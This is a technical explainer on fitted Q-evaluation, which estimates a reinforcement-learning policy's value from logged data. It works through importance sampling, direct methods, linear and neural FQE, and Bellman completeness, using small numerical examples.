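# Fitted Q-evaluation: estimating a policy's value from logged data, and making the estimate pessimistic

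## What problem does fitted Q-evaluation solve?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates how well a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, would perform, using only records of what happened under other policies. It is a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Suppose a hospital has ten years of records of the doses its physicians chose and how the patients fared, and someone proposes a new dosing rule. Off-policy evaluation means using only those records to estimate how patients would do under the new rule. The new rule is called the target policy, and the physicians' habits, which may well be a mixture of many rules, are called the behaviour policy.

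*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) gives the usual reasons why people cannot simply run a new policy to measure its value: running it may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. In robotics and marketing, a bad policy costs money before anyone notices the problem. In medicine and public policy, controlled experiments are often hard to arrange.

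*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced FQE for a closely related purpose, which was to learn policies from existing data subject to limits. For instance, a simulated car had to drive fast but also smoothly and in its lane. Checking a constraint on an ordinary classifier is easy because you can run the training data through it and count the results. But a driving policy affects which situations come up next, so the old data do not show what the car would encounter under a new policy. Checking the constraint therefore requires off-policy evaluation, for which the paper used FQE.

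### Policies, values and Q-functions

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the process is in a state s (the patient's condition, the car's position and speed), the policy picks an action a, a reward r follows, and the process moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history, which is called the Markov property. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

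A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The policy value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial states onwards,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the expectation runs over the initial states, the policy's choices and the randomness of the transitions. J(π) is the single number that off-policy evaluation tries to estimate.

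FQE gets at it through a richer object, the Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The first action is free, in that it need not be one that π would ever choose. To recover the policy value, average the true Q-function over the initial states and over the actions that π takes in them:

J(π) = E[Q^π(s₀, a₀)], with s₀ an initial state and a₀ drawn from π.

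The averaging is easy because the starting states in the log can serve as the sample of initial states, provided the new policy would start from the same kind of states. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding Q^π.

What makes Q^π findable is a consistency condition. The Bellman operator T^π takes any function f of states and actions and returns another:

(T^π f)(s, a) = E[r + γ f(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π in the next state s′.

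The return after any action is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so T^π leaves Q^π unchanged, and Q^π is the only function with that property. Applying T^π repeatedly to any starting function converges to Q^π, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A log alone is not enough to apply T^π exactly, because the expectation involves unknown rewards and transitions. FQE replaces each application with a regression on the logged data.

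### An example with one state

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, compares methods on a problem with one state and two actions. In the version used here, the actions are "go", which gives a reward of 1, and "stop", which gives a reward of 0. Both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9.

The behaviour policy flips a fair coin at every step. It earns 0.5 per step on average, so its value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The target policy always goes, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

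The target policy's Q-function has the values Q^π(go) = 10 and Q^π(stop) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because stopping once forfeits one reward and the policy then goes for ever. Applying T^π leaves both values unchanged. The target policy always chooses go, so J(π) = 10. Averaging the two values by the log's coin flips would instead give 9.5, which is the value of a random first step followed by going for ever, and not the value of the target policy or the logging policy. The returns in the log average 5, and the task is to estimate the target policy's value of 10 from that same log.

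### Reweighting trajectories

The oldest family of methods is importance sampling. Take each logged trajectory (one episode from start to finish), compute its discounted return, and multiply it by

[π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … ,

one ratio per step, where π_b is the behaviour policy. Then average over trajectories. Trajectories that the target policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy did count for more, and the estimate is unbiased as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take.

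In the example, each go multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single stop makes the weight zero. Cutting trajectories off at 20 steps keeps about 8.78 of the full value of 10. A logged trajectory matches the target policy for all 20 steps with probability 1/2^20, or roughly one in a million, and then has a weight of 2^20. With a log of 1,000 trajectories, the estimate is zero about 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise usually around 9,200. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 8.78 over many such logs, but nobody has that many logs. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 105 million trajectories.

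Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove this in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* with almost the same construction: a log of actions chosen by coin flip, a target policy that always takes the same action, and a single reward of 1 at the end. With n trajectories of H steps, the variance is exactly (2^H − 1)/n, so each further step roughly doubles it. More generally, if C is the largest ratio a single step can contribute, Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with the square root of C^H/n. C^H stays bounded as H grows only if C exceeds 1 by at most order 1/H, which means the target policy hardly differs from the behaviour policy.

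There are repairs, of varying strength:

- Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This tames the absurd estimates of 9,200 but introduces bias. In the construction of Guo and colleagues the estimate is 0 until a matching trajectory turns up and exactly right afterwards, so it still takes on the order of 2^H trajectories.
- Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. In the one-state example this cuts the 105 million trajectories to about 227,000. The variance still grows about 1.62-fold with every step added.
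- Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, reweight states instead of trajectories, by the ratio of how often the two policies visit each one. In the example, the corresponding ratio for the state together with the action go is 2, at every step, and nothing multiplies up. In larger problems someone has to estimate these ratios, which normally means fitting a function.

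*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the plain estimator is exponential in the horizon, and that the per-decision and state-based versions can make it quadratic in some cases. But it also gives two-step problems in which the per-decision version has higher variance than the plain estimator (0.2448 against 0.12 in one of them).

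Importance sampling still has two advantages. It does not fit a function, so a poor choice of function cannot bias it. It also does not require the recorded states to be Markov, which matters when the log omits something relevant, as medical records usually do. But the plain version needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the analyst has to estimate when humans made the decisions.

In general, a better unbiased estimator cannot keep these merits and avoid the exponential growth in variance. Jiang and Li derive a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when one assumes nothing about states and treats every distinct history as its own state. The bound contains the same squared products of ratios, multiplied by the randomness of the transitions. Avoiding the growth therefore requires a further assumption about the problem.

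### Direct methods, with and without a model

The other main family makes such assumptions. Its name, the "direct method", comes from *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011), which dealt with one-step problems. There, the method estimates the reward function from the data, then evaluates the policy using the estimate in place of actual rewards. For sequences of decisions, it likewise fits a function by regression, then computes the policy value as though the fitted function were the true one. "Direct" refers to this last step, which uses the target policy itself in the calculation and needs no importance weights to turn the behaviour policy's returns into the target policy's.

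Direct methods differ in what they fit. A model-based method fits a model of the environment, which gives the next-state probabilities and expected reward for each state and action. It then simulates the target policy in this model and adds up the rewards. In the example, a little logged data is enough to establish that go has reward 1, stop has reward 0 and both lead back to the same state. Simulating "always go" then gives a value of 10.

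A model-free method, such as FQE, skips the environment and fits the Q-function. In the example it looks for two numbers that satisfy

Q(go) = 1 + 0.9 × Q(go) and Q(stop) = 0 + 0.9 × Q(go),

finds 10 and 9, and reads off the value of the target policy's first action. "Model-free" can mislead a reader with a background in statistics, since a fitted Q-function is a regression model like any other. The word means only that there is no model of the environment's dynamics. The practical attraction is that a Q-function gives one number for each state and action, where a model of the dynamics has to give a whole distribution over next states.

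Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the distinction for convenience but call it "arguably blurry". Jiang and Xie help to explain why, remarking that when a table can hold a separate entry for each state and action, estimating the environment and solving it is a special case of FQE. The two methods differ when the problem is too large for a table and the regression has to generalise.

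### Why this avoids the exponential, and what it costs

There are 2^20 possible sequences of 20 actions in the example, and all of them pass through the same state. Importance sampling needs logged sequences that match the target policy's, whereas a direct method needs logged examples of the individual states the target policy would visit and the actions it would take there. The direct method can combine these examples because, under the Markov property, what follows a state does not depend on how the process got there. A single logged trajectory of 20 coin flips contains both go and stop unless all 20 flips come out the same, which happens about twice in a million. Importance sampling would almost certainly give that trajectory a weight of zero, even though the trajectory contains everything needed to work out that the target policy is worth 10.

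The log still has to represent the states and actions that the target policy would visit, a requirement called coverage. If the behaviour policy had never chosen to go, no method could tell from the log what reward going brings. Huang and Jiang (2022) note in *Beyond the Return* that, with coverage and a suitable set of functions to fit, the amount of data FQE needs grows only polynomially with the horizon.

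Experiments show the same broad pattern. Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that long horizons made all of them less accurate, especially those that rely on importance weights. A large mismatch between the two policies also hurt every estimator, but when there was little data as well, direct methods had the advantage. FQE came within 10% of the best estimator in 23.7% of conditions, compared with 4.7% for the best importance-sampling estimator. A hybrid that uses importance weights to correct FQE reached 30.0%, though no method was consistently best.

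The drawback of FQE is that its estimates can be biased. If the recorded state leaves out something that matters, stitching together pieces of different trajectories is no longer valid. Bias can also come from the function class F, the set of functions from which the regression may choose, such as linear functions of given features or neural networks of one architecture. F may not contain the true Q-function, and even if it does, that isn't enough for FQE, which needs a stronger condition called Bellman completeness.

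Jiang and Li argue that regression-based estimates should not be trusted, because the error a function class introduces generally cannot be estimated from the data, and every assumption made in an evaluation lowers its credibility. This is compatible with FQE's good results in simulation, where the experimenters could check its estimates by running the target policy, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

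The one-state example shows how large the error can be. Suppose F contains only constant functions, which assign the same number c to go and to stop. Half the logged rows then have the regression target 1 + 0.9c and half have 0.9c, so the best constant fit is 0.5 + 0.9c. Repeating the regression leads to c = 5, but the true value is 10. With more data from the same coin-flipping policy, the estimate concentrates more tightly around 5.

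## How does the algorithm work, step by step?

FQE turns the search for Q^π into a series of ordinary regressions. It needs a target policy, a discount factor γ, a function class F and a log of transitions. Each row of the log, (s, a, r, s′), records a state, the action the behaviour policy took there, the reward and the next state. Le and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Choose a starting function Q₀ from F.
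2. In round k, compute a regression target for every row of the log: y = r + γQ_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the target policy's action in the next state.
3. Fit Q_k to these targets by least squares. That is, find the function f in F with the smallest average of (f(s, a) − y)² over the log.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after K rounds.
5. Average Q_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states. The result is the estimate of J(π).

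"Batch Policy Learning under Constraints" starts from a random Q-function, though starting from zero is simpler and makes the results easier to interpret. The paper also uses costs instead of rewards, which only changes the sign of the estimated value.

The regression's input always uses the logged action a, even if the target policy would never take it, because r and s′ resulted from that action. The regression target assumes that the target policy chooses every action from s′ onwards. FQE doesn't use the behaviour policy's next action, so it doesn't need that policy's probabilities, and the rows don't have to come from complete episodes. If a row ends an episode, the regression target is just r. A program that omits this rule will count rewards from after the episode has ended.

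For a stochastic policy, the target averages the previous round's predictions over the actions the policy might take:

y = r + γ Σ_a π(a|s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a).

Step 5 needs the same averaging. If the target policy in the one-state example (go pays 1, stop pays 0, γ = 0.9) chooses go with probability 0.8, the target for a go row is 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 Q(go) + 0.2 Q(stop)]. Over the rounds, the estimates converge to Q(go) = 8.2 and Q(stop) = 7.2. Their weighted average is 8, the correct value of a policy that earns 0.8 per step.

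The learning method of Le and colleagues produces mixtures of policies. Each mixture picks one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. To evaluate a mixture, they run FQE on each policy in it and average the resulting values. Averaging over actions at each step would instead evaluate a policy that makes a new random pick at every step, which can behave quite differently.

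### Where the algorithm came from

FQE is a small modification of fitted Q-iteration, a method for learning a good policy from logged data, which Le and colleagues credit to Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005). Fitted Q-iteration uses the target

y = r + γ max_a Q_{k−1}(s′, a),

with the best-looking action in the next state. FQE puts the target policy's action there instead, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

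The change matters whenever the target policy is not the best one. If the policy in the one-state example always stops, FQE gives Q(go) = 1 and Q(stop) = 0, because going once earns a reward of 1 and the policy stops at every step after that. Fitted Q-iteration gives 10 and 9 on the same log, regardless of the target policy.

It is less clear who first used the method for evaluation. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that the earliest explicit reference seems to be Le and colleagues, and describe FQE as a policy-learning algorithm reduced to its evaluation step. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, present the same procedure under the older name of fitted Q-iteration, cite textbooks for it, and list Fonteneau and colleagues (2013) among earlier methods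 with function approximation. The name FQE therefore dates from 2019, but the idea is probably older.

### The one-state example, round by round

In an example where the policy always chooses go, F can be a table with one entry per action, initially all zero. In the first round, the targets equal the rewards, which are 1 for go rows and 0 for stop rows. In the second round, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for go rows and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for stop rows. Both targets use the value of go from the first round, because the policy chooses go next.

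| Rounds | Q(go) | Q(stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 8.95 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 |

After K rounds, Q(go) equals 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(K−1), the discounted reward from K steps of going. K rounds therefore evaluate the policy over a horizon of K steps. Jiang and Xie use this to analyse FQE. They treat the function from round k as the Q-function of a problem with k steps left, instead of as the kth guess at Q^π.

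You can also use this to choose how many rounds to run. If the reward is the same at every step, stopping after K rounds leaves out a fraction γ^K of the total discounted reward. Getting that fraction below 1% takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

If Q₀ isn't zero, it acts like a final reward at the end of the horizon, discounted by γ^K. Starting both entries at 20 gives Q(go) = 13.49 after ten rounds, so a short run can overshoot as well as undershoot. This problem doesn't arise when the number of steps is fixed. Duan and Wang consider that case without discounting. They set the value after the last step to zero and work backwards, with one regression per step.

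The only error in the table comes from the missing steps, because rewards and transitions are fixed and F can represent any pair of numbers. With a real log, each regression adds its own error, which later rounds carry forward.

### What each regression computes

In most problems, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so rows with identical inputs can have different targets. If the regression could choose any function, the one that minimises the squared error would give the average target for each state and action. With unlimited data, that average is exactly (T^π Q_{k−1})(s, a), so the regression would apply the Bellman operator without requiring the transition probabilities.

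With the restriction to F, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E_D[(f(s, a) − y)²] = E_D[(f(s, a) − (T^π Q_{k−1})(s, a))²] + E_D[Var(y | s, a)],

where E_D is the average over the distribution of the logged data. The second part is the scatter of the targets around their mean. It depends on Q_{k−1}, which is fixed during the round, and not on f. Minimising the loss therefore finds the function in F closest to T^π Q_{k−1}, or in geometric terms projects T^π Q_{k−1} onto F.

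Which function in F is closest depends on the log. A state-action pair that makes up 10% of the rows gets 10% of the weight, however often the target policy would visit it. With unlimited data, the weights don't matter if F can represent T^π Q_{k−1} exactly, because that function minimizes the error under any weighting. Otherwise, they can change the estimate, as they do with the constant functions that gave 5 on the coin-flipping log. If a fraction w of the rows are go, the estimate converges to 10w. It is 9 when 90% of the rows are go and 1 when 10% are, although the true value is 10 in both cases.

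The projection can also outweigh the shrinking of errors that makes repeated use of T^π converge, and in some problems the rounds diverge.

### Why not minimise the one-step error directly?

A natural question is why FQE needs rounds. The true Q-function satisfies Q = T^π Q, so one might look for the function that comes closest to satisfying its own equation, by minimising

E_D[(f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))²]

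over f, where f(s′, π) is the average of f(s′, a′) over the policy's actions. Unlike FQE, this has a single loss that one can watch go down.

But in general it gives the wrong answer when transitions are random, even with unlimited data and a function class that contains Q^π. Suppose a process starts in state A, which has only one action and no reward. Half the time the episode ends there. Otherwise the process moves to state B, which gives a reward of 1, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, B has value 1 and A has value 0.9 × ½ = 0.45.

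Write a and b for the candidate values. Per episode, the expected loss is

½a² + ½(a − 0.9b)² + ½(b − 1)².

The first two terms come from the two ways of leaving A, and the third comes from the visits to B. At the true values, the loss is 0.2025, because A's single value can't match both outcomes. The minimum is about 0.144, at b = 0.71 and a = 0.32. Lowering the value of B brings the two outcomes from A closer in value, which reduces the loss by more than the error at B adds. The method would estimate the policy's value as 0.32, when the true value is 0.45.

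Jiang and Xie show that, in general, the loss equals the mean squared Bellman error, which we want to minimise, plus the variance of the target r + γf(s′, π). Unlike the label noise in ordinary regression, this variance depends on the candidate function f, because f appears in the target. Minimising the loss therefore favours functions whose values vary too little across the possible next states. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, as in the go/stop example, the variance is zero and the problem disappears.

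FQE gets the small example right. With all values starting at zero, the first round gives B a value of 1 and A a value of 0. In the second round, half the rows from A have a target of 0 and half have 0.9, so the fit for A is 0.45. The two outcomes still differ just as much, but changing the current fit can't reduce that difference, because the targets use the previous round's values.

Jiang and Xie credit Baird (1995) with identifying this problem and proposing to fix it by drawing two independent next states for each state and action. The product of the two one-step errors is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error because the noise in the two draws is independent. This method is called double sampling, and the problem is now known by the same name. Double sampling works in a simulator, where one can return to a state and draw another next state. But a log usually has one next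 state per row, and a patient with exactly the same condition and history of measurements may never appear again.

There is also a remedy for logged data, which Jiang and Xie take from Antos and colleagues (2008): estimate the variance and subtract it. This means fitting a second function g to the targets that f generates, and choosing f to minimise

L(f; f) − min_g L(g; f),

where L(g; f) is the average of (g(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))². The second term estimates the variance only if g can represent T^π f, which, when f and g come from the same class, is the Bellman completeness condition again. The search is also harder. Every change in f changes the regression for g, and Jiang and Xie say it is unclear whether the problem is tractable with neural networks. FQE needs only a sequence of standard regressions, at the price of having no overall loss that falls from one round to the next. (The minimisation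 here is a way of fitting Q^π. Some pessimistic methods also minimise over Q-functions, but they look for the lowest policy value among the functions that the data leave plausible.)

### The linear version

FQE becomes explicit matrix algebra when F consists of linear functions of given features. Let φ(s, a) be a column of d features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and dose, and write Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw, with a vector of weights w. Let φ^π(s′) be the average of φ(s′, a′) over the actions the target policy takes in s′. Duan and Wang compute three quantities from the log:

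Σ̂ = λI + Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) φ(s_i, a_i)ᵀ,

R̂ = Σ̂⁻¹ Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) r_i,

M̂ = Σ̂⁻¹ Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) φ^π(s′_i)ᵀ.

The term λI is an optional penalty on large weights, with I the identity matrix. R̂ contains the weights from regressing the rewards on the features, and M̂ contains those from regressing the next state's features on the current ones. With a discount factor added to their recursion, a round of FQE is

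w_k = R̂ + γM̂w_{k−1}.

The algorithm uses the log only to compute R̂ and M̂, so later rounds don't have to reread it. The estimate after K rounds is ν₀ᵀw_K, where ν₀ is the average of the features over the initial states and the target policy's first actions.

In the one-state example, one feature marks go and another marks stop. With λ = 0, the reward weights are R̂ = (1, 0). Both rows of M̂ are (1, 0) because the target policy chooses go next, whichever action came first. The recursion then reproduces the table above.

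If the rounds converge, the limit satisfies w = R̂ + γM̂w. Without the penalty, multiplying through by Σ̂ gives

Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) [φ(s_i, a_i) − γφ^π(s′_i)]ᵀ w = Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) r_i.

This is the least-squares temporal-difference solution, or LSTDQ. It chooses Q so that the one-step errors r + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a), weighted by any one of the features, average to zero over the log. Because this condition doesn't square the errors, it avoids the variance problem of the direct method. Jiang and Xie note that the variance-corrected minimisation of Antos and colleagues has the same solution for linear functions. One can also solve the equation directly instead of running the rounds. A solution may exist even when the rounds diverge, but its existence doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

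Duan and Wang prove that linear FQE gives exactly the same number as a model-based method. Written out, and starting from zero, the estimate after K rounds is

ν₀ᵀR̂ + γν₀ᵀM̂R̂ + γ²ν₀ᵀM̂²R̂ + … + γ^(K−1) ν₀ᵀM̂^(K−1)R̂.

The terms are the predicted rewards at the first step, the second step, and so on. M̂ acts as a model of how features evolve under the target policy, and R̂ as a model of rewards. Fitting these two models directly and simulating the policy in them would give the same estimate.

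The equivalence holds because linear least squares is additive, meaning that the fit to r + γQ_{k−1}(s′, π) is the fit to r plus γ times the fit to Q_{k−1}(s′, π). A neural network trained on the sum of two targets generally doesn't equal the sum of networks trained on each target separately, so the equivalence doesn't carry over to neural networks. Even in the linear case, the model's implied transition "probabilities" are weights on the next states in the log, and Duan and Wang point out that these weights need not form a proper probability distribution.

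The estimate can also be written as a weighted average of the logged rewards, much like importance sampling. In a log of 500 go rows and 500 stop rows, each go reward gets a weight of 20 and each stop reward a weight of 0, and the average over the 1,000 rows is 10. The weight of 20 is the discounted number of steps, 10, times 2, because the target policy chooses go twice as often as the behaviour policy.

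### With neural networks

When F is a class of neural networks, finding the best fit exactly is infeasible. Practitioners replace each regression with many small gradient steps, each computed on a minibatch, which is a random sample of rows from the log. They also keep two copies of the network, one that is being trained and another, called the target network, that supplies Q_{k−1} in the targets. The documentation of d3rlpy, a public library for offline reinforcement learning, gives the loss with separate parameters for the two copies.

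The target network serves as the frozen estimate from the previous round. Every so often the program copies the current weights into it, which starts a new round. This only approximates separate rounds, because training continues from the current weights instead of starting afresh, and it may move on before the network has fitted the old targets well. If gradients also flowed through the targets, the program would minimise the one-step error directly, which would introduce the double-sampling problem.

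Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, need another approximation because the average over the policy's actions becomes an integral. This is usually done by sampling actions from π(·|s′) and averaging the predictions. Even one sampled action gives targets with the right mean, and the regression averages out the noise it adds, but more samples reduce that noise. The d3rlpy loss formula has one action, π(s′). Someone evaluating a stochastic policy should check that the software samples this action, because always taking the most likely one would evaluate a different policy.

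Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, provide a recent example. They train digital twins, which are simulators of real systems learned from data, to rank candidate policies correctly, and use FQE to obtain the rankings that the simulator should reproduce. For six simulated control tasks, from a pendulum to a four-legged robot, they used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers of 256 units, SiLU activations, layer normalisation |
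| Input and output | State and action together; one Q-value |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.0003, gradient norm clipped at 10 |
| Batch size | 1,024 transitions |
| Training length | 200 epochs (passes through the log) |
| Target network | Copy of the current weights, renewed every 5 epochs |
| Actions sampled per next state | 32 |
| Rewards | Standardised to mean 0 and variance 1; predictions scaled back afterwards |
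| Number of networks | One per policy |

For four of the tasks, the log had 60,000 transitions, 10,000 from each of six candidate policies. That makes an epoch about 59 minibatches, so the network takes roughly 300 gradient steps between target updates and nearly 12,000 in total.

Renewing the target network every 5 epochs for 200 epochs gives 40 rounds, so the horizon is about 40 steps. Amad and van der Schaar trained most of the policies with a discount factor of 0.97. If FQE used the same factor, about 30% of the total discount weight lies beyond the horizon (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). This may matter little for ranking policies, which was their purpose, but the calculation is worth doing before copying the settings to estimate a policy's value.

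Standardising the rewards is meant to handle reward scales that vary between tasks and to make training more stable, but it also reduces the error from a short horizon. Once the mean has been subtracted, starting with predictions near zero amounts to assuming that the policy will earn the average logged reward. In the one-state example, the standardised rewards are +1 for go and −1 for stop. Ten rounds from zero, scaled back, give Q(go) = 8.26 instead of 6.51. In a process that never ends, subtracting a mean of μ lowers every policy's value by μ/(1 − γ), which is easy to add back. If episodes can end early, the right correction depends on how long the policy's episodes last, which the analyst doesn't know. Dividing rewards by a constant without subtracting anything avoids this problem.

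Other versions differ in network size and loss function. Paine and colleagues used wider networks, with a hidden size of 1,024 and four blocks of layers, and 250,000 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. These were the defaults of the policy-learning code they built on. They trained the networks to predict a distribution over returns with a cross-entropy loss, instead of a single number with squared error, and found the estimates similar either way. They wrote that choosing such settings without access to the true policy values was an open problem.

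FQE is computationally demanding mainly because every target policy needs its own fit, since changing the policy changes all the targets. Paine and colleagues evaluated 256 policies per task at 250,000 gradient steps each, or 64 million steps in total. A new reward function also needs a new fit. The constrained learning method of Le and colleagues evaluates two policies in each round, on the main cost function and on every constraint, so their driving problem with two constraints takes six FQE runs per round. Linear FQE needs much less recomputation because Σ̂ depends on neither the policy nor the rewards. A new policy changes only M̂ and ν₀, and a new reward function changes only R̂.

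## What must the function class be able to represent?

The function class F should contain the target policy's true Q-function, Q^π, a condition called realizability. In ordinary regression, if the class contains the true function and the data are plentiful and varied, least squares will find it. Realizability is not enough for FQE, because each round fits a different function, T^π Q_{k−1}, which F may not contain even if it contains Q^π.

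### A two-state example that diverges

In their survey, Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) with showing that FQE can diverge even with unlimited data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter class that contains Q^π. The example has two states with one action each, so a function only needs one value per state. Both states lead to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The class gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, where w can be any number, so setting w = 0 gives the true values.

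Suppose half the logged rows start in each state. If the previous round ended with the parameter w_old, the regression target is 2γw_old in every row, because both states lead to state 2. The next round picks the w that minimises

½(w − 2γw_old)² + ½(2w − 2γw_old)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw_old, so each round multiplies w by 1.2γ. When γ is above 5/6, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the estimates grow without limit. At γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 1.14, so 50 rounds multiply the initial error by about 700. More data would not help, since there is no noise to average out.

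A run that starts at exactly zero stays there only if the recorded rewards are also exactly zero. If small errors in the rewards push the first fit to w = 0.01, the same push recurs in every round, and w reaches about 50 after 50 rounds.

The cause is that the Bellman operator and the regression shrink errors by different measures. Take γ = 0.95 and start from w = 1:

| Stage | Values of states 1 and 2 | Largest error | Root-mean-square error over the log |
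|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| After the regression | 1.14, 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.80 |

The Bellman operator reduces the largest error but increases the average error over the log, and the regression does the opposite. Both errors are 14% larger at the end of the round. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) traces FQE's instability to this mismatch.

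Convergence also depends on the composition of the log. If a fraction p of the rows start in state 2, the multiplier is 2γ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). At γ = 0.95, it drops below 1 once p exceeds about 0.82. The process moves to state 2 after one step and stays there, so in a log that resembled a long run of the process, nearly all rows would start in state 2 and the estimate would converge.

### Bellman completeness

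The usual way to rule out this behaviour is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that T^π f is in F for every f in F. The two-state class violates this assumption because the Bellman operator turns the values (1, 2) into (1.9, 1.9), which do not have the form (w, 2w).

Under completeness, F contains the target function of every regression. With unlimited data covering every state and action, the fit is exactly T^π Q_{k−1}, so each round of FQE applies the Bellman operator exactly and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a finite log, each round has the statistical error of an ordinary regression. The assumption has to cover all of F, not only the functions that a run produces, because those depend on the random data and aren't known in advance.

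For a finite class, completeness implies realizability. Applying T^π repeatedly to any function in F produces functions that stay in F and converge to Q^π, so Q^π is also in F. The two-state example shows that the converse is false.

Completeness rarely holds exactly, so theorists also measure how badly a class violates it. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance, over all f in F, between T^π f and the closest function to it in F:

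sup_{f∈F} min_{g∈F} ‖g − T^π f‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the logged data. In the two-state example, the image (1.9, 1.9) is 0.60 away from its closest fit, (1.14, 2.28). The distance grows in proportion to w, so without a limit on w the inherent Bellman error is infinite. If the class only allows |w| up to 1, it no longer contains (1.14, 2.28). The closest function is then (1, 2), and the inherent Bellman error is 0.64. With |w| up to 10, it is 6.4.

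Limiting the parameter stops the divergence but doesn't fix the estimate. With |w| ≤ 1 and a start at w = 0.1, w grows for about 18 rounds, reaches 1 and stays there. The run looks converged, but the estimated values are 1 and 2 when the true values are zero. Realizability does not prevent this either, since the class includes w = 0, which gives the true values.

### A larger class can be worse

In ordinary regression, a richer class can need more data, but its best approximation to the truth is at least as good. Completeness works differently, because every function added to F brings an image under the Bellman operator that F must also contain. Here are five classes for the two-state example, all of which contain the correct answer:

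| Class | Complete? | Effect of FQE rounds at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only (0, 0) | Yes | Always correct |
| (0, 0) and (1, 2) | No | A run that starts at (1, 2) stays there |
| All pairs (w, 2w) | No | Errors grow by a factor of 1.14 |
| All pairs (c, c) | Yes | Errors shrink by a factor of 0.95 |
| All pairs of numbers | Yes | The largest error shrinks by at least a factor of 0.95 |

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that adding one function can destroy completeness, as adding (1, 2) does in the second row. The image of (1, 2) is (1.9, 1.9), which is much closer to (1, 2) than to (0, 0), so the regression keeps picking (1, 2). Both (w, 2w) and (c, c) have one parameter, so having few parameters isn't what causes the problem.

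This makes it hard to choose a class. An analyst who suspects that the features are too crude might add one, but this could make FQE less stable even if it brings F closer to Q^π. In the example, enlarging the class from (0, 0) to (w, 2w) makes FQE unstable, and enlarging it again to all pairs of numbers makes it stable. The analyst could check for this problem by calculating the inherent Bellman error, but that requires T^π, and an analyst who knew T^π would not need FQE.

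### When completeness holds

A table with a separate entry for every state and action is always complete, since it can represent any function. For larger problems, completeness usually comes from some structure in the environment.

The standard example is a linear Markov decision process. In this model, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in known features φ(s, a):

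R(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ and P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′).

Substituting these into the Bellman operator gives

(T^π f)(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ[θ + γ Σ_{s′} ψ(s′) f(s′, π)].

This is linear in φ(s, a) for any f and π, so linear functions of φ form a complete class for every target policy. The two-state example is not a linear process in its feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Both states move to state 2 with probability 1, but linearity would make that probability twice as high from state 2 as from state 1.

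Grouping states also gives a complete class, made up of the functions that are constant within groups, if all states in a group have the same reward for each action and the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. In the two-state example, both states have zero reward and lead to the same place, so the analyst can merge them, which gives the class (c, c). Merging go and stop into one value, as in the constant-function example, is not a valid abstraction because they have different rewards.

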